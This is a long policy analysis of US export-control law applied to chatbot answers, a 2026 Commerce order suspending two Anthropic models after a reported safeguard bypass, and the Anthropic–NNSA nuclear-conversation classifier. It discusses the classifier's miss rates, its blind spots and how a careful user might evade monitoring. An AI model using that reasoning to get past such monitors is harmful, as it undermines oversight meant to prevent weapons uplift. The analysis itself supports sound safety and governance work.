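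The EAR define "technology" as information necessary for the development, production, use, maintenance or repair of an item, among other activities. It can take any form, including a blueprint or a conversation, according to the Defense Technology Security Administration's *Technology Definitions*. This definition alone is broad enough to cover advice on repairing a lawnmower, but a transfer that is subject to the EAR does not necessarily need a licence. A licence is usually needed when the Commerce Control List names the item or technology and the government restricts exports of it to the destination. Some users and uses also make a licence necessary.

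When someone in the United States releases technology or source code to a foreign person there, US law treats the release as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Lawyers call this a "deemed export". A release can be a spoken or written exchange, or an inspection that reveals the technology. US citizens and lawful permanent residents are not foreign persons under this rule.

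These rules do not cover published information. Information counts as published once the public can get it without restrictions on sharing it, as with a library book, an open website or a journal anyone can subscribe to. The rules also do not cover the results of fundamental research if the researchers intend to publish them.

These exemptions create a problem for people who study weapons risks. If researchers decide to keep their results confidential, any technology in those results can become subject to the EAR, yet fear of an information hazard is a common reason to do so. A biosecurity expert might decide not to publish a dangerous finding but explain it to a company's safety team in San Francisco. If the finding contains controlled technology, she could be exporting it to the home country of every foreign engineer in the room. Researchers can keep the exemption if they voluntarily submit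 their work to US government review before publication and follow the outcome.

The EAR also restrict some activities of US persons, anywhere in the world, that relate to the spread of nuclear explosives, missiles, and chemical or biological weapons. These provisions govern what a person does, so showing that each fact was already published may not be a complete defence.

### What Part 810 adds for nuclear help

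The Energy Department's rules on assistance to foreign nuclear activities are in Part 810 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations. They cover uranium enrichment, the reprocessing of spent fuel, fuel fabrication, and the reactor vessel and the equipment closest to it. "Assistance" includes instruction, training, working knowledge and consulting services (according to the copy of the rules at CustomsMobile), which are close to what people use chatbots for.

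Under a general authorisation, companies may provide most kinds of help with ordinary power reactors in a list of approved countries, such as France, Japan and Canada, but must report what they did. They need specific permission from the Secretary of Energy to transfer enrichment or reprocessing technology to any country.

Part 810 also doesn't cover publicly available information, but an interpretation or analysis of that information may fall under the rules if it is not itself public, according to the Department of Energy's *Part 810 Frequently Asked Questions*. This qualification is important for language models because most of what they do is explain and interpret public information. The edition of the rules from the Government Publishing Office (2012) had already excluded from "public information" any explanation or interpretation that was not itself public.

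### A vibrating pump

Suppose a French engineering student in Ohio asks an American company's chatbot why a pump is vibrating. She describes the noise and the age of the bearings, and the chatbot suggests a cause and a repair.

If the pump is for a swimming pool, the relevant rules are the EAR. The answer is information for repairing an item, so it could be "technology". The parts that restate the manufacturer's online manual are already published and fall outside the rules. The diagnosis of her particular pump may never have been published, so sending it to her may be a deemed export to France. But an ordinary pool pump is not on the control list, and France is not under embargo, so the company should not need a licence.

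If the pump moves the main coolant through a commercial power reactor, Part 810 covers it. The chatbot can repeat public documents freely, but its diagnosis is not itself public, so it may count as assistance. Because France is an approved country, the general authorisation would probably cover the answer, and the company would report it to the Energy Department afterwards. If the student were Indian, the company might need specific permission, because India is not on the approved list.

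If a chatbot user were a citizen of both France and Iran, the Commerce Department and the Energy Department would apply different export rules to her. Commerce goes by her most recent citizenship or permanent residency, while Energy considers every foreign allegiance and tells companies to request an advisory opinion in such cases. Energy normally responds within 30 days, but the chatbot answers her in a few seconds, probably without knowing her nationality.

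Nothing in this conversation would help anyone make a weapon, but the company can't say what the law requires until it knows what the pump is for, whether the answer is available elsewhere and which passports the user holds. A human consultant would normally learn all three before signing a contract.

### Is a chatbot's answer an export?

The case for Stewart's warning is that the legal definitions fit a model's replies. A reply to a foreign national is a written exchange, and a human adviser who sent the same words from the same building could need a licence. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, considers three things the government might treat as the export: the model's weights (the numbers that make it work), its outputs, or any access to it. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), he writes that the definition of technology arguably covers outputs.

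However, much of what a model writes about technical subjects restates public material, which is exempt from export controls. The rules are also based on the assumption that exporters know what they are sending and to whom. A company whose model answers millions of questions does not choose each item and recipient, although it could be at fault if it ignored clear signs of a weapons project.

The argument for treating access alone as an export is weaker. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that BIS has treated cloud computing as a service outside the EAR. The current definitions of export and release come from a rule issued six years before ChatGPT appeared, in which the Bureau of Industry and Security (2016) explained that potential access to technology does not reveal it and so is not a release. Someone who uses a chatbot does not see its weights or source code.

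The government could reply that a competitor can ask a model huge numbers of questions and train its own system on the answers (distillation). But the deemed-export rule exempts object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though an expert can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. By analogy, ordinary use of a model should not count as a release just because someone could, with much effort, use the answers to copy it. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would extend export controls to remote use of controlled technology. Rozenshtein notes that the House acted because these controls had not traditionally covered foreign access to software run as a service.

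Stewart's sentence is therefore right about some answers but too broad. The legal risk is greatest when an answer goes to a foreign national, contains something unpublished, and concerns either a listed technology or a nuclear activity under Part 810. An answer with unpublished content is also more likely to give uplift, since the user could not have found it online. Export law and uplift testing developed separately, but they should often flag the same conversations. However, a single answer can breach an export rule, whereas Anthropic's biological safeguards are aimed mainly at sustained help.

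### The directive of June 2026

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against hacking and other misuse. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected partners who defend computer systems.

Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on a Friday, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He ordered the company not to give foreign nationals anywhere in the world access to either model without a licence, and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order included Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality as they logged in, so it disabled both models for everyone.

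Lutnick had used an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS impose a licence requirement on one company immediately and without public consultation. BIS had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Lutnick's letter cited a rule against exports for foreign military intelligence and a statute on interim controls for emerging technology, according to Harvard Law Review. Neither is specific to CBRN weapons. The military intelligence rule covers a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but Lutnick applied the order to foreign nationals of every country.

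Commerce might instead have put the model on the control list. The Biden administration had created a list entry for model weights, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule. The printed regulations still included a provision on model weights in April 2026. BIS does not enforce the entry, according to Andrew Reddie of the University of California, Berkeley, in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026).

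The government was concerned about cyberattacks. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Lutnick wrote of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries might obtain the models, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that he had given no specific details. A Wall Street Journal reporter told Sy and Hudgins of PBS that officials were also thinking about safeguards against bioweapons. Both sides, however, said the Amazon finding concerned software flaws.

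Accounts differ on how serious the weakness was. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said it could make a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic called the finding minor, and a person close to the company denied that it had refused. The company later reported that less capable models, including competitors', could do the same things. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts publicly asked the government to lift the restrictions. This considerably supports Anthropic's account, but the government has not published its own assessment, so outsiders cannot compare the two.

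### Who was consulted

The day before the order, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about the weakness, according to Axios' *They screwed us*. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The administration's relations with Anthropic were already poor. Some weeks earlier, it had threatened the company with export controls over a foreign organisation's access to an earlier Mythos model, and Anthropic had withdrawn that access.

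S&P Global (2026) reported that in July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that the order had come from the government's own evaluation and "wasn't based on a phone call". He said Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation was responsible for assessing models.

Kessler also confirmed that the order had not gone through an interagency review. The State, Defense and Energy departments normally review export licence applications, but BIS does not need their formal agreement to send an "is informed" letter. Anthropic said that the government had tested Fable 5 and explicitly approved its release, which would mean that the order stopped a product another part of the government had just cleared.

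In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter from Representative Sam Liccardo's office, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick which technical evaluations lay behind the order, whether other public models had the same capability, and what would persuade the department to lift it. They also asked whether Commerce had carried out the interagency review and public notice that the emerging-technology statute requires. On June 23 the company Legion Legaltech sued, arguing among other things that the models' outputs are informational materials, which a sanctions law protects from control.

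### Eighteen days

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost daily. On June 26 Lutnick allowed a list of trusted organisations to use Mythos 5 again and exempted foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic from the controls. He cited "significant progress" and Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on standards and releases, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day.

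By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that, by Anthropic's figures, blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The Commerce Department's testers examined the old and new safeguards and, Anthropic says, agreed that both were extremely strong. The company promised government testers earlier access to its most advanced models, faster warning of serious weaknesses, and computing power for joint research. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others began drafting a common scale for rating the severity of safeguard weaknesses.

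The government can defend the order by pointing to the repair and several commitments it obtained in less than three weeks. Some emergencies would also justify acting before a rule exists. If a public model were giving people effective help with a dangerous virus, few would want officials to wait for a comment period. Kessler told Congress that companies now know BIS has tools to limit the spread of their models if they ignore the voluntary testing process the president set up on June 2.

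But the fix was a better filter, which the order had not required. Martijn Rasser argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026) that the United States lacks both a standard way to evaluate such risks and proportionate remedies for them. Export law made this worse because it restricts access by nationality, and consumer chatbots generally don't distinguish users that way. An order aimed at foreign intelligence services therefore also cut off American security teams. It also barred Anthropic's foreign engineers from the model, including any who might have helped fix it. If weaker models could indeed do the same things, the order deprived adversaries of very little.

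Stewart's questions would have been useful to officials. To decide whether Fable 5 offered anything new and whether a worldwide ban was proportionate, they would have had to compare it with other models before acting. They may have made that comparison, but they have published nothing that shows it.

A biological or nuclear case could go the same way, with higher stakes. BIS could again send a letter within hours, and it would not need the agreement of the Energy Department, whose NNSA holds much of the government's knowledge of nuclear weapons. BIS can act this quickly partly because the process leaves out the people best able to judge the danger. After June 2026, a company also has reason to worry that an outside tester's report could force its main product off the market, so it may become more selective about which testers it lets in.

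The settlement also left the law unclear, because Commerce dropped the restriction without giving up the theory that access to a model can count as an export. Lutnick wrote in a letter of June 30 that Anthropic no longer needed a licence for exports of the models, "including deemed export", according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

A narrower order covering only particular outputs would be easier to defend legally and easier to obey, since a company can filter certain answers without knowing anyone's nationality. But the government would have to tell the company's engineers which answers to block, and for nuclear weapons, part of that list may be classified.

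## The nuclear classifier built by Anthropic and the NNSA

In August 2025, Anthropic and the NNSA, the US nuclear weapons agency, announced a classifier they had built together for nuclear conversations with Claude. The NNSA did not reveal its secrets, and Anthropic did not have to show the agency any user's conversations.

Six months later President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the NNSA told its teams to pause work that involved the company's models. The order arose from a dispute over how the military could use Claude, not over the risk that Claude might help someone build a bomb.

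### Testing in a top secret setting

Anthropic and the NNSA began working together in April 2024, more than a year before they announced the classifier in August 2025. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* reported in November 2024 that the NNSA had been testing Claude since April. Anthropic's announcement said the work had started "last April", which readers at the time could have taken to mean April 2025. Salem (2026), in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, instead writes that the two teamed up in August 2025.

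The NNSA's red teaming started with Claude 3 Sonnet and moved on to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had introduced that June. Anthropic prepared the models for government use through its existing partnership with Amazon Web Services, and the pilot was due to run until February 2025. The company believed nobody had used a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, in a top secret environment before.

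The testers needed that environment because their questions could be as sensitive as the model's answers. A question about a weapon's design could reveal secret information to Anthropic, and marking the model's answers right or wrong could reveal even more, so the testers had to run the model on their own premises. In the biology tests of 2023, by contrast, outside experts had used Anthropic's models through the company's interface and explained to its staff what was dangerous.

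Wendin Smith, who led the NNSA's work on counterterrorism and counterproliferation, told Axios that the government needed to test whether AI could produce outputs that posed nuclear or radiological risks. The pilot had begun six months before the national security memorandum of October 2024, in which President Biden called for classified tests of this kind.

Anthropic did not disclose what the NNSA found, but it planned to share its findings with scientific laboratories and other organisations so that they could run their own tests. The public knows roughly how the testing worked but not whether Claude's answers to the testers ever contained anything dangerous.

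### A list that engineers could read

The NNSA identified problematic output, the step that Stewart had said must come before any classifier. After about a year of red teaming, it gave Anthropic a list of risk indicators that distinguish possible weapons development from ordinary talk about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's team to read it.

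Similarly, a bank's fraud investigators can tell cashiers to look out for customers who seem to be taking instructions over the phone. The cashiers can act on that sign without knowing which gang the investigators are following.

Anthropic's policy and safeguards teams turned the list into software that labels conversations as they happen. The ideal test would have used real conversations that NNSA experts had labelled, but Anthropic had to protect its users' data, and the NNSA could not reveal everything that made a conversation worrying.

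Anthropic and the NNSA used invented examples to develop the classifier. The NNSA supplied some prompts, and Anthropic used them to generate hundreds more, some concerning and some harmless. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the number at more than 300. Anthropic ran these through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked whether the scores matched the correct labels. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier based on the agency's comments, and the two repeated the process.

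By August 2025 Anthropic was running the classifier on part of Claude's traffic as an experimental addition to its other safeguards. The company wrote that the technical work had been easier than getting a national security agency and a private firm to work together. This is plausible, since Anthropic had already deployed classifiers for biological weapons with Claude Opus 4.

The list leaves out any information the engineers are not allowed to read, so the classifier could miss a conversation that approaches a secret in a way the list does not describe. The NNSA's checks may have closed some of these gaps, because the checkers could draw on more than the list contained, but they could only correct examples that somebody had thought to write.

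### What the test scores imply

In preliminary testing, the classifier labelled 96.2% of prompts correctly. It caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, so all its errors were concerning prompts that it passed as harmless. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* first described these errors as harmless conversations that the classifier had flagged, but was later corrected. The difference matters because a missed prompt may leave a weapons project undetected, while a false alarm puts an innocent person under suspicion.

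Anthropic did not report how many of the test prompts were concerning, but the published percentages allow an estimate. The classifier mislabeled 3.8% of all prompts and 5.2% of the concerning ones. If every error was a concerning prompt that it missed, concerning prompts made up 3.8 ÷ 5.2, or about 73%, of the test. With 300 prompts, that means about 220 were concerning, of which the classifier missed about 11, and only about 80 were harmless.

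Eighty harmless prompts is a small sample for concluding that false alarms are rare. A classifier that wrongly flags 3.7% of harmless prompts would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 80 (0.963^80 ≈ 0.05). At the usual 95% confidence level, the test therefore rules out only false-positive rates above about 3.7%. The miss rate is also uncertain and could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 9%.

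Even these ranges assume that real conversations resemble the test prompts. Anthropic generated the prompts from the NNSA's examples, built the classifier from the NNSA's list, and refined it over several rounds of the same kind of test. The classifier will therefore probably do better on these prompts than on text from other sources.

A larger difficulty is that nearly three in four test prompts were concerning, whereas hardly any real conversations are. Suppose a shop's alarm gate catches 95% of thieves and goes off for 1% of honest customers. If one customer in 10,000 is a thief, nearly everyone the guard stops will be honest, because honest customers so greatly outnumber thieves.

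The same sum for a million conversations, of which 100 are concerning, gives about 95 genuine flags. The number of false ones depends on the false-positive rate:

| False-positive rate | False flags per million conversations | Share of flags that are genuine |
|---|---|---|
| 3.7% | about 37,000 | about 1 in 390 |
| 1% | about 10,000 | fewer than 1 in 100 |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | about 1 in 12 |
| 0.01% | about 100 | about half |

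The test results are consistent with every rate in the table, and overall accuracy doesn't help in choosing between them. A program that never flagged anything would be right 99.99% of the time on this traffic, even though it would have scored only 27% on the test prompts.

The larger false-positive rates in the table are probably too high for Claude's traffic as a whole. Most people ask about subjects like spreadsheets and recipes, which a nuclear classifier should seldom flag. A 1% rate makes more sense for conversations about nuclear subjects alone. If 1 in 100 of those were concerning, about half the flags would be genuine. Anthropic's announcement does not give the real proportion, so nobody outside the company can work out how many innocent conversations the classifier flags for each concerning one.

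### False alarms from the news

Anthropic found false alarms once the classifier was running on real conversations. Events in the Middle East had drawn attention to nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some users who were only discussing the news. It had flagged none of the harmless prompts in the preliminary test, so those invented prompts had evidently missed some of the ways ordinary people talk about nuclear weapons.

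A second program sorted out these cases by reviewing many flagged conversations together, a method Anthropic calls hierarchical summarisation. One person who asks how close a country is to having a nuclear bomb may look suspicious, but when many people ask on the day of an air strike, they are probably reacting to the news.

This second step makes a high false-positive rate more manageable, because a person need not read every flagged conversation. It can't recover anything the classifier missed, since it covers only flagged conversations. It might also dismiss a genuine case along with the harmless ones if someone with bad intentions asked similar questions during the same week. Anthropic does not report in its announcement how often either problem occurs.

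Anthropic presented the classifier as a monitor, so a false flag uses up some of a reviewer's time, and the user may never notice. If the company used the same classifier to block answers, each false flag would leave a user without an answer. An error rate that is tolerable for monitoring could therefore be too high for blocking.

The classifier was also tested by accident when some of Anthropic's red teamers, who didn't know it was running, sent Claude deliberately concerning prompts as part of their routine work. It identified the prompts as potentially harmful. In one respect this is better evidence than the results on invented prompts, because the red teamers had no reason to tailor their prompts to the classifier. But Anthropic didn't say how many prompts there were, and catching prompts written to be alarming is weak evidence that the classifier would catch a patient specialist trying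 to look harmless.

### Can Claude leak what it never learned?

Heidy Khlaaf, who has a background in nuclear safety, is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation. She calls Anthropic's promise that Claude won't help anyone build a nuclear weapon "security theater". She argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, the classifier has nothing to protect.

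Anthropic trains its models on sources such as public internet pages, purchased or private datasets and text written by other models, and there is no sign that any of it is classified. But a document can become classified even if its author has never seen classified information. In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed a nuclear weapon on paper using only public information. The government classified his work and made it illegal to distribute, according to Princeton CITP's *AI “Born Secret”?*, an article on the Atomic Energy Act. A model that combines public facts well could in principle produce such a design too.

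However, his case supports Khlaaf's argument in another way. If a student could get that far in a library in 1976, a chatbot adds less than one might fear, and neither a library nor a chatbot can supply the nuclear material.

The classifier is also useful when Claude's answers are not. It labels conversations, and a user who keeps asking for weapons information is worth noticing even if the answers don't help them.

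Khlaaf's doubt weakens the evidence for the classifier more than the idea behind it. Because Anthropic withheld the NNSA's findings, outsiders cannot tell whether Claude had any dangerous nuclear ability. If the testers got nothing dangerous out of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model may have lacked the knowledge. In that case, the result would be little evidence that their indicators cover what a more capable model could do.

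Anthropic justifies the classifier mainly by what future models might be able to do. The company argues that as models become more capable, developers need to keep watching for dangerous technical knowledge, and that they cannot assess nuclear risks alone. That is a good reason to start early, because more than a year passed between the first tests and a working classifier. The argument does not establish that Claude gives anyone uplift towards a nuclear weapon, and Anthropic does not claim in its announcement that it does.

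Another concern is whether a private company should have sensitive nuclear information at all. The shareable list was meant to avoid this problem by letting engineers build the classifier without needing the secrets behind the list. The Defense Department did give Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after vetting it for 18 months, which allows the company to support classified projects, but a clearance does not entitle every employee to every secret. Building the classifier from the list addresses this concern fairly well, and better than having the company's engineers sit in on the classified tests.

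Users also have an interest in what the government learns about them. The NNSA validated the classifier with invented prompts, so it did not need real conversations. Anthropic did not explain in its announcement what happens when a real conversation turns out to be concerning, or when it would tell the authorities.

### The order of February 2026

Anthropic and the Energy Department worked together more closely after the classifier. Anthropic announced a multi-year partnership under the Genesis Mission, the department's programme for using AI in science. The partnership could affect work at all 17 national laboratories. Anthropic listed the nuclear classifier among the projects the two had already completed. Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026) reported that Claude was available across Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which employs nearly 10,000 scientists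 and researchers.

Meanwhile, Anthropic was negotiating with the Pentagon, which wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic accepted most of these uses but refused to allow lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. According to Salem, The Washington Post reported that the dispute reached a crisis over whether the military could use Claude to shoot down a missile in a hypothetical nuclear attack.

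On February 27 Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the same day that he was designating Anthropic a supply chain risk. The government usually applies that label to foreign adversaries (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*). The law Hegseth used defines the risk as one that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a national security system. Hegseth also announced that companies doing business with the military could no longer do business with Anthropic.

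Within days the NNSA told its teams to "pause work" it funded wherever they were using Anthropic's models, and sent the company "stop-work" orders, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The day after Trump's post, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees civilian nuclear safety, turned down a request to authorise a Claude model. On March 6 Salem quoted an NNSA spokesperson as saying that the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and all its uses of the company's technology.

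The court's account doesn't name the projects that stopped. But the instruction would have covered red teaming, because testing a model requires using it, and Trump's order made no exception for safety tests. The nuclear testing therefore very likely stopped, at least for a time.

The classifier runs on Anthropic's own systems, so an order to federal agencies could not switch it off. But Anthropic needs the NNSA to tell it when the indicators are out of date and to check the labels after any change. The published tests covered Claude 3 and 3.5 Sonnet, and by September 2026 Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5. The indicators that NNSA experts drew up for the older models may miss ways a newer one could help with nuclear weapons development.

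Testing a model for nuclear risk is different from buying it. A government is entitled to choose its suppliers, and the Pentagon had a real objection to a contractor that set conditions on military work. But the public kept using Claude whatever the Pentagon decided, so the government still had reason to know what information people could get from it. The administration could have made an exception for safety testing with very little downside.

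### Two courts and two designations

Anthropic sued on March 9, and its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) named the Energy Department and its secretary, Chris Wright, among many other agencies and officials. On March 26 a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the president's order, Hegseth's directive and the designation.

The injunction restored the legal position of February 27, but it did not guarantee that the nuclear work would resume. The judge left the agencies free to take any lawful step they could have taken before the order, so an agency could still decide, for ordinary reasons, not to work with Anthropic.

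In April Anthropic briefed several agencies on Mythos, a new model with strong hacking skills, and the National Security Agency and NASA reportedly began using it. Senator Mark Warner told a hearing in June that the tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours, according to AP's *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). He attributed the information to the general who heads the National Security Agency. The government was thus letting Anthropic's model test some of its most sensitive computers while still arguing in court that the company was a security risk. The Commerce Department issued its export order against two of Anthropic's models also in June.

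On August 27 the San Francisco judge ruled that the government had punished Anthropic unlawfully for its public criticism. She found that the official case for the designation consisted of a four-page memorandum. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque, which left only its argument that it could not trust the company. She ruled against most of the agencies Anthropic had sued, but on one claim she found for those that had taken no relevant action or only interim measures.

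The Pentagon had also designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under a second law. Anthropic challenged that designation in Washington and lost by two votes to one on September 25. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). The Pentagon may therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it for defence work. The panel delayed the effect of its decision (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026), and Anthropic said it was considering further review.

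The San Francisco judgment is more relevant to the nuclear work because it deals with the president's order to all agencies. The Washington ruling concerns the Pentagon, and the NNSA is part of the Energy Department. But the San Francisco case may not be over. The government had appealed the March injunction, and both sides had agreed to pause that appeal until the Washington court ruled.

In late 2026 it was not publicly clear whether the NNSA had resumed testing Claude. Anthropic (2026) publishes short summaries of its models' safety tests, and those for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 cover chemical and biological weapons but do not mention nuclear ones. The weapons threshold in these summaries also refers only to chemical and biological weapons, whereas the one Anthropic applied to Claude Opus 4 in 2025 covered all CBRN weapons. The summaries are selective, so they are weak evidence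 that Anthropic's models are no longer tested for nuclear risks, but they suggest that Anthropic now says less about such tests when it describes a new model to the public.

### An offer to other developers

Anthropic hoped from the start that other companies would copy the classifier. In August 2025 it promised to share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum as a blueprint for any company that wanted to build similar safeguards with the NNSA. A spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily implement the tool.

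No other developer appears to have announced that it has adopted the classifier. One may have done so quietly, since a company gains little by telling people exactly what it monitors. The Forum did discuss nuclear risks, including at workshops in Vienna.

The claim that other developers could "easily" adopt the classifier may also have been too optimistic. A developer can copy the software or the method, but would still have to test the classifier on its own users' conversations and build a second step to handle false alarms. It would also need time from the NNSA, which has to find cleared experts for each new partner.

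Anthropic and the NNSA had worked together for nearly two years when, in 2026, Anthropic's dispute with a different government department affected their partnership. This gave other companies another reason to hesitate, since they might reasonably wonder how long a similar partnership would last. But until other companies run similar classifiers, Anthropic's protects only its own products, and a person who fears that Anthropic is watching can take the same questions to another chatbot.

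## The Vienna workshops on AI and nuclear security

Anthropic developed its nuclear classifier with one government agency, and they did much of the work in secret. In the second half of 2025, the Frontier Model Forum tried a more open approach with the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP). They brought AI developers together with nuclear security experts to ask whether a model could help someone steal nuclear material or sabotage a nuclear facility.

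The experts thought AI was more likely to speed up existing threats than to create new ones. VCDNP then published a report concluding that the nuclear side would bear most of the responsibility for dealing with the problem. The Forum had paid for the talks, and one of the report's two authors worked there.

### Six months of talks

Austria's foreign ministry and CNS, the Monterey centre, founded VCDNP in 2010 as a non-governmental organisation. It trains diplomats and hosts discussions in Vienna, where the IAEA is based. Sarah Case Lackner, a VCDNP senior fellow who had worked on nuclear security at the IAEA, wrote the centre's report with Zaheed Kara, an AI safety researcher. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance* (2025), they explain that their two fields had had little contact.

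VCDNP and the Forum held online meetings in July and October and consulted experts separately. They asked three questions:

1. Which abilities of the most advanced models would most help someone planning to steal nuclear material or sabotage a facility?
2. What does assessing this risk require that infrastructure security and cybersecurity do not already cover?
3. Which countermeasures would work best, whether in the model, in the software around it or at the nuclear facility, and who could put them in place?

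Lackner and Kara's *Artificial Intelligence Models and Systems* (2025), a primer for diplomats, came out in October. Like Bajema's 2024 primer, it explains how AI works and where it fails. It also warns that determined and skilled attackers can get around many of the safeguards in models.

On December 2 the organisers held a half-day meeting and then a panel discussion. Kara spoke alongside Rodney Busquim e Silva of the IAEA's nuclear security division, Ross King of the Austrian Institute of Technology, and Kitty Lai, who analyses nuclear and radiological terrorism for INTERPOL. Both events followed the Chatham House Rule, according to VCDNP's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2025). Under that rule people may repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. The rule makes it easier to speak frankly, but outsiders can't tell which opinions came from AI companies.

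VCDNP released its report the same day, so the December meeting came too late to influence it. The Forum published its own account at the end of January.

### Leaving out weapon design

Discussing weapon design would have required classified information, so the organisers asked about an earlier obstacle, getting nuclear material out of the heavily guarded facilities where countries keep it. Lackner and Kara reason that a model can therefore be dangerous if it helps someone get past the guards, even without any information about weapon design.

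They limited the talks to theft of the kinds and amounts of material most directly usable in a crude bomb, and to sabotage that would release enough radiation to harm people outside the site.

This choice made the talks much easier to arrange. The NNSA had needed a top secret computing environment to test Claude, while VCDNP and the Forum could start with video calls. The choice also limited the discussion to problems participants could act on. A plant operator can reconsider what it publishes, and a developer can learn which outcomes nuclear experts fear most, without either seeing a classified design.

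But secrecy remained a problem. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) first describes the change of subject as a way to avoid the need for classified information, but later lists restricted information as a major obstacle, because facilities also keep their security arrangements and weak points secret. Without those details, developers struggle to design realistic tests or decide what level of model ability should worry them.

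The organisers' largest omission was governments that want nuclear weapons, even though the NPT exists mainly to stop more states from getting them. A government can use material from its own facilities or try to produce more, and its own guards will not stop it. Some experts Shaw and colleagues interviewed had worried that AI might make secret production easier, but that was outside the scope of the Vienna talks.

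They also left out the stores of highly radioactive material that someone could use in a radiological weapon, and the risks of AI systems that nuclear facilities install themselves. These omissions are reasonable for a first project with a few meetings, but as a result the findings are about terrorists and saboteurs, and leave largely unanswered whether AI will help more countries build a bomb.

### Faster, but probably not new

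The participants were most concerned about a model's ability to gather and combine public information. Nuclear operators and regulators publish a great deal, partly because safety reviews, environmental assessments and court cases are open to the public. In the past people often had to request these documents and read them one by one, and few had the time or technical knowledge to learn much from them.

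A house buyer faces a similar task on a small scale. By combining the old sales listing, the planning application and a few street photographs, the buyer may learn something about the house that none of them shows alone. A model can combine thousands of pages in this way and explain the technical parts.

The experts generally agreed that AI would help attackers most with choosing a target and planning the attack. It would help less during the attack itself, because at the best-protected sites someone would probably still have to get inside. They also discussed cyberattacks and convincing false messages to staff, which also threaten hospitals and water companies.

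Participants disagreed about how much of this was new. Some pointed out that software could already sift large amounts of data before the latest models existed. This is the baseline problem again, but the Vienna findings rest on discussion, not on measurements like those in the biology studies. Neither report gives the number of participants or how many held each view, so "generally agreed" could mean a large majority or a few confident speakers.

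Researchers could learn more without creating a security risk. They could, for example, write documents about an imaginary factory and test how much more people can work out from them with a model than with a search engine. The Forum has said it may design tests that use no classified or sensitive information, which would be a clear improvement on asking experts for their impressions.

Participants were also unsure what makes nuclear security different. Panellists in December cited the amount of public information and how strongly an attack would affect public opinion about nuclear energy. But the Forum reports that experts repeatedly compared the risks with those to other critical infrastructure. If the comparison holds, much of the work belongs with people who already protect power grids and other essential services, and a separate nuclear programme may duplicate it.

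### How the two reports differ

Lackner and Kara wrote mainly for the people who run and regulate nuclear facilities. They recommend that these readers manage their data more carefully, consider physical security and cybersecurity together, check suppliers, and prepare staff for more convincing deception. They also want regular, informal meetings with AI developers in which remarks are not attributed. They suggest that civil society organisations with close links to both fields, a group that includes VCDNP, could host these meetings.

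The Forum spent more of its report on the difficulties developers face. In biology or chemistry, a developer can often identify knowledge that is dangerous in itself, but facts about a nuclear facility may be harmless until someone combines them to get around its security. This makes it hard to decide what a model should refuse to discuss. The Forum concluded that it might be better to concentrate on testing and strengthening facilities than on the abilities of AI models.

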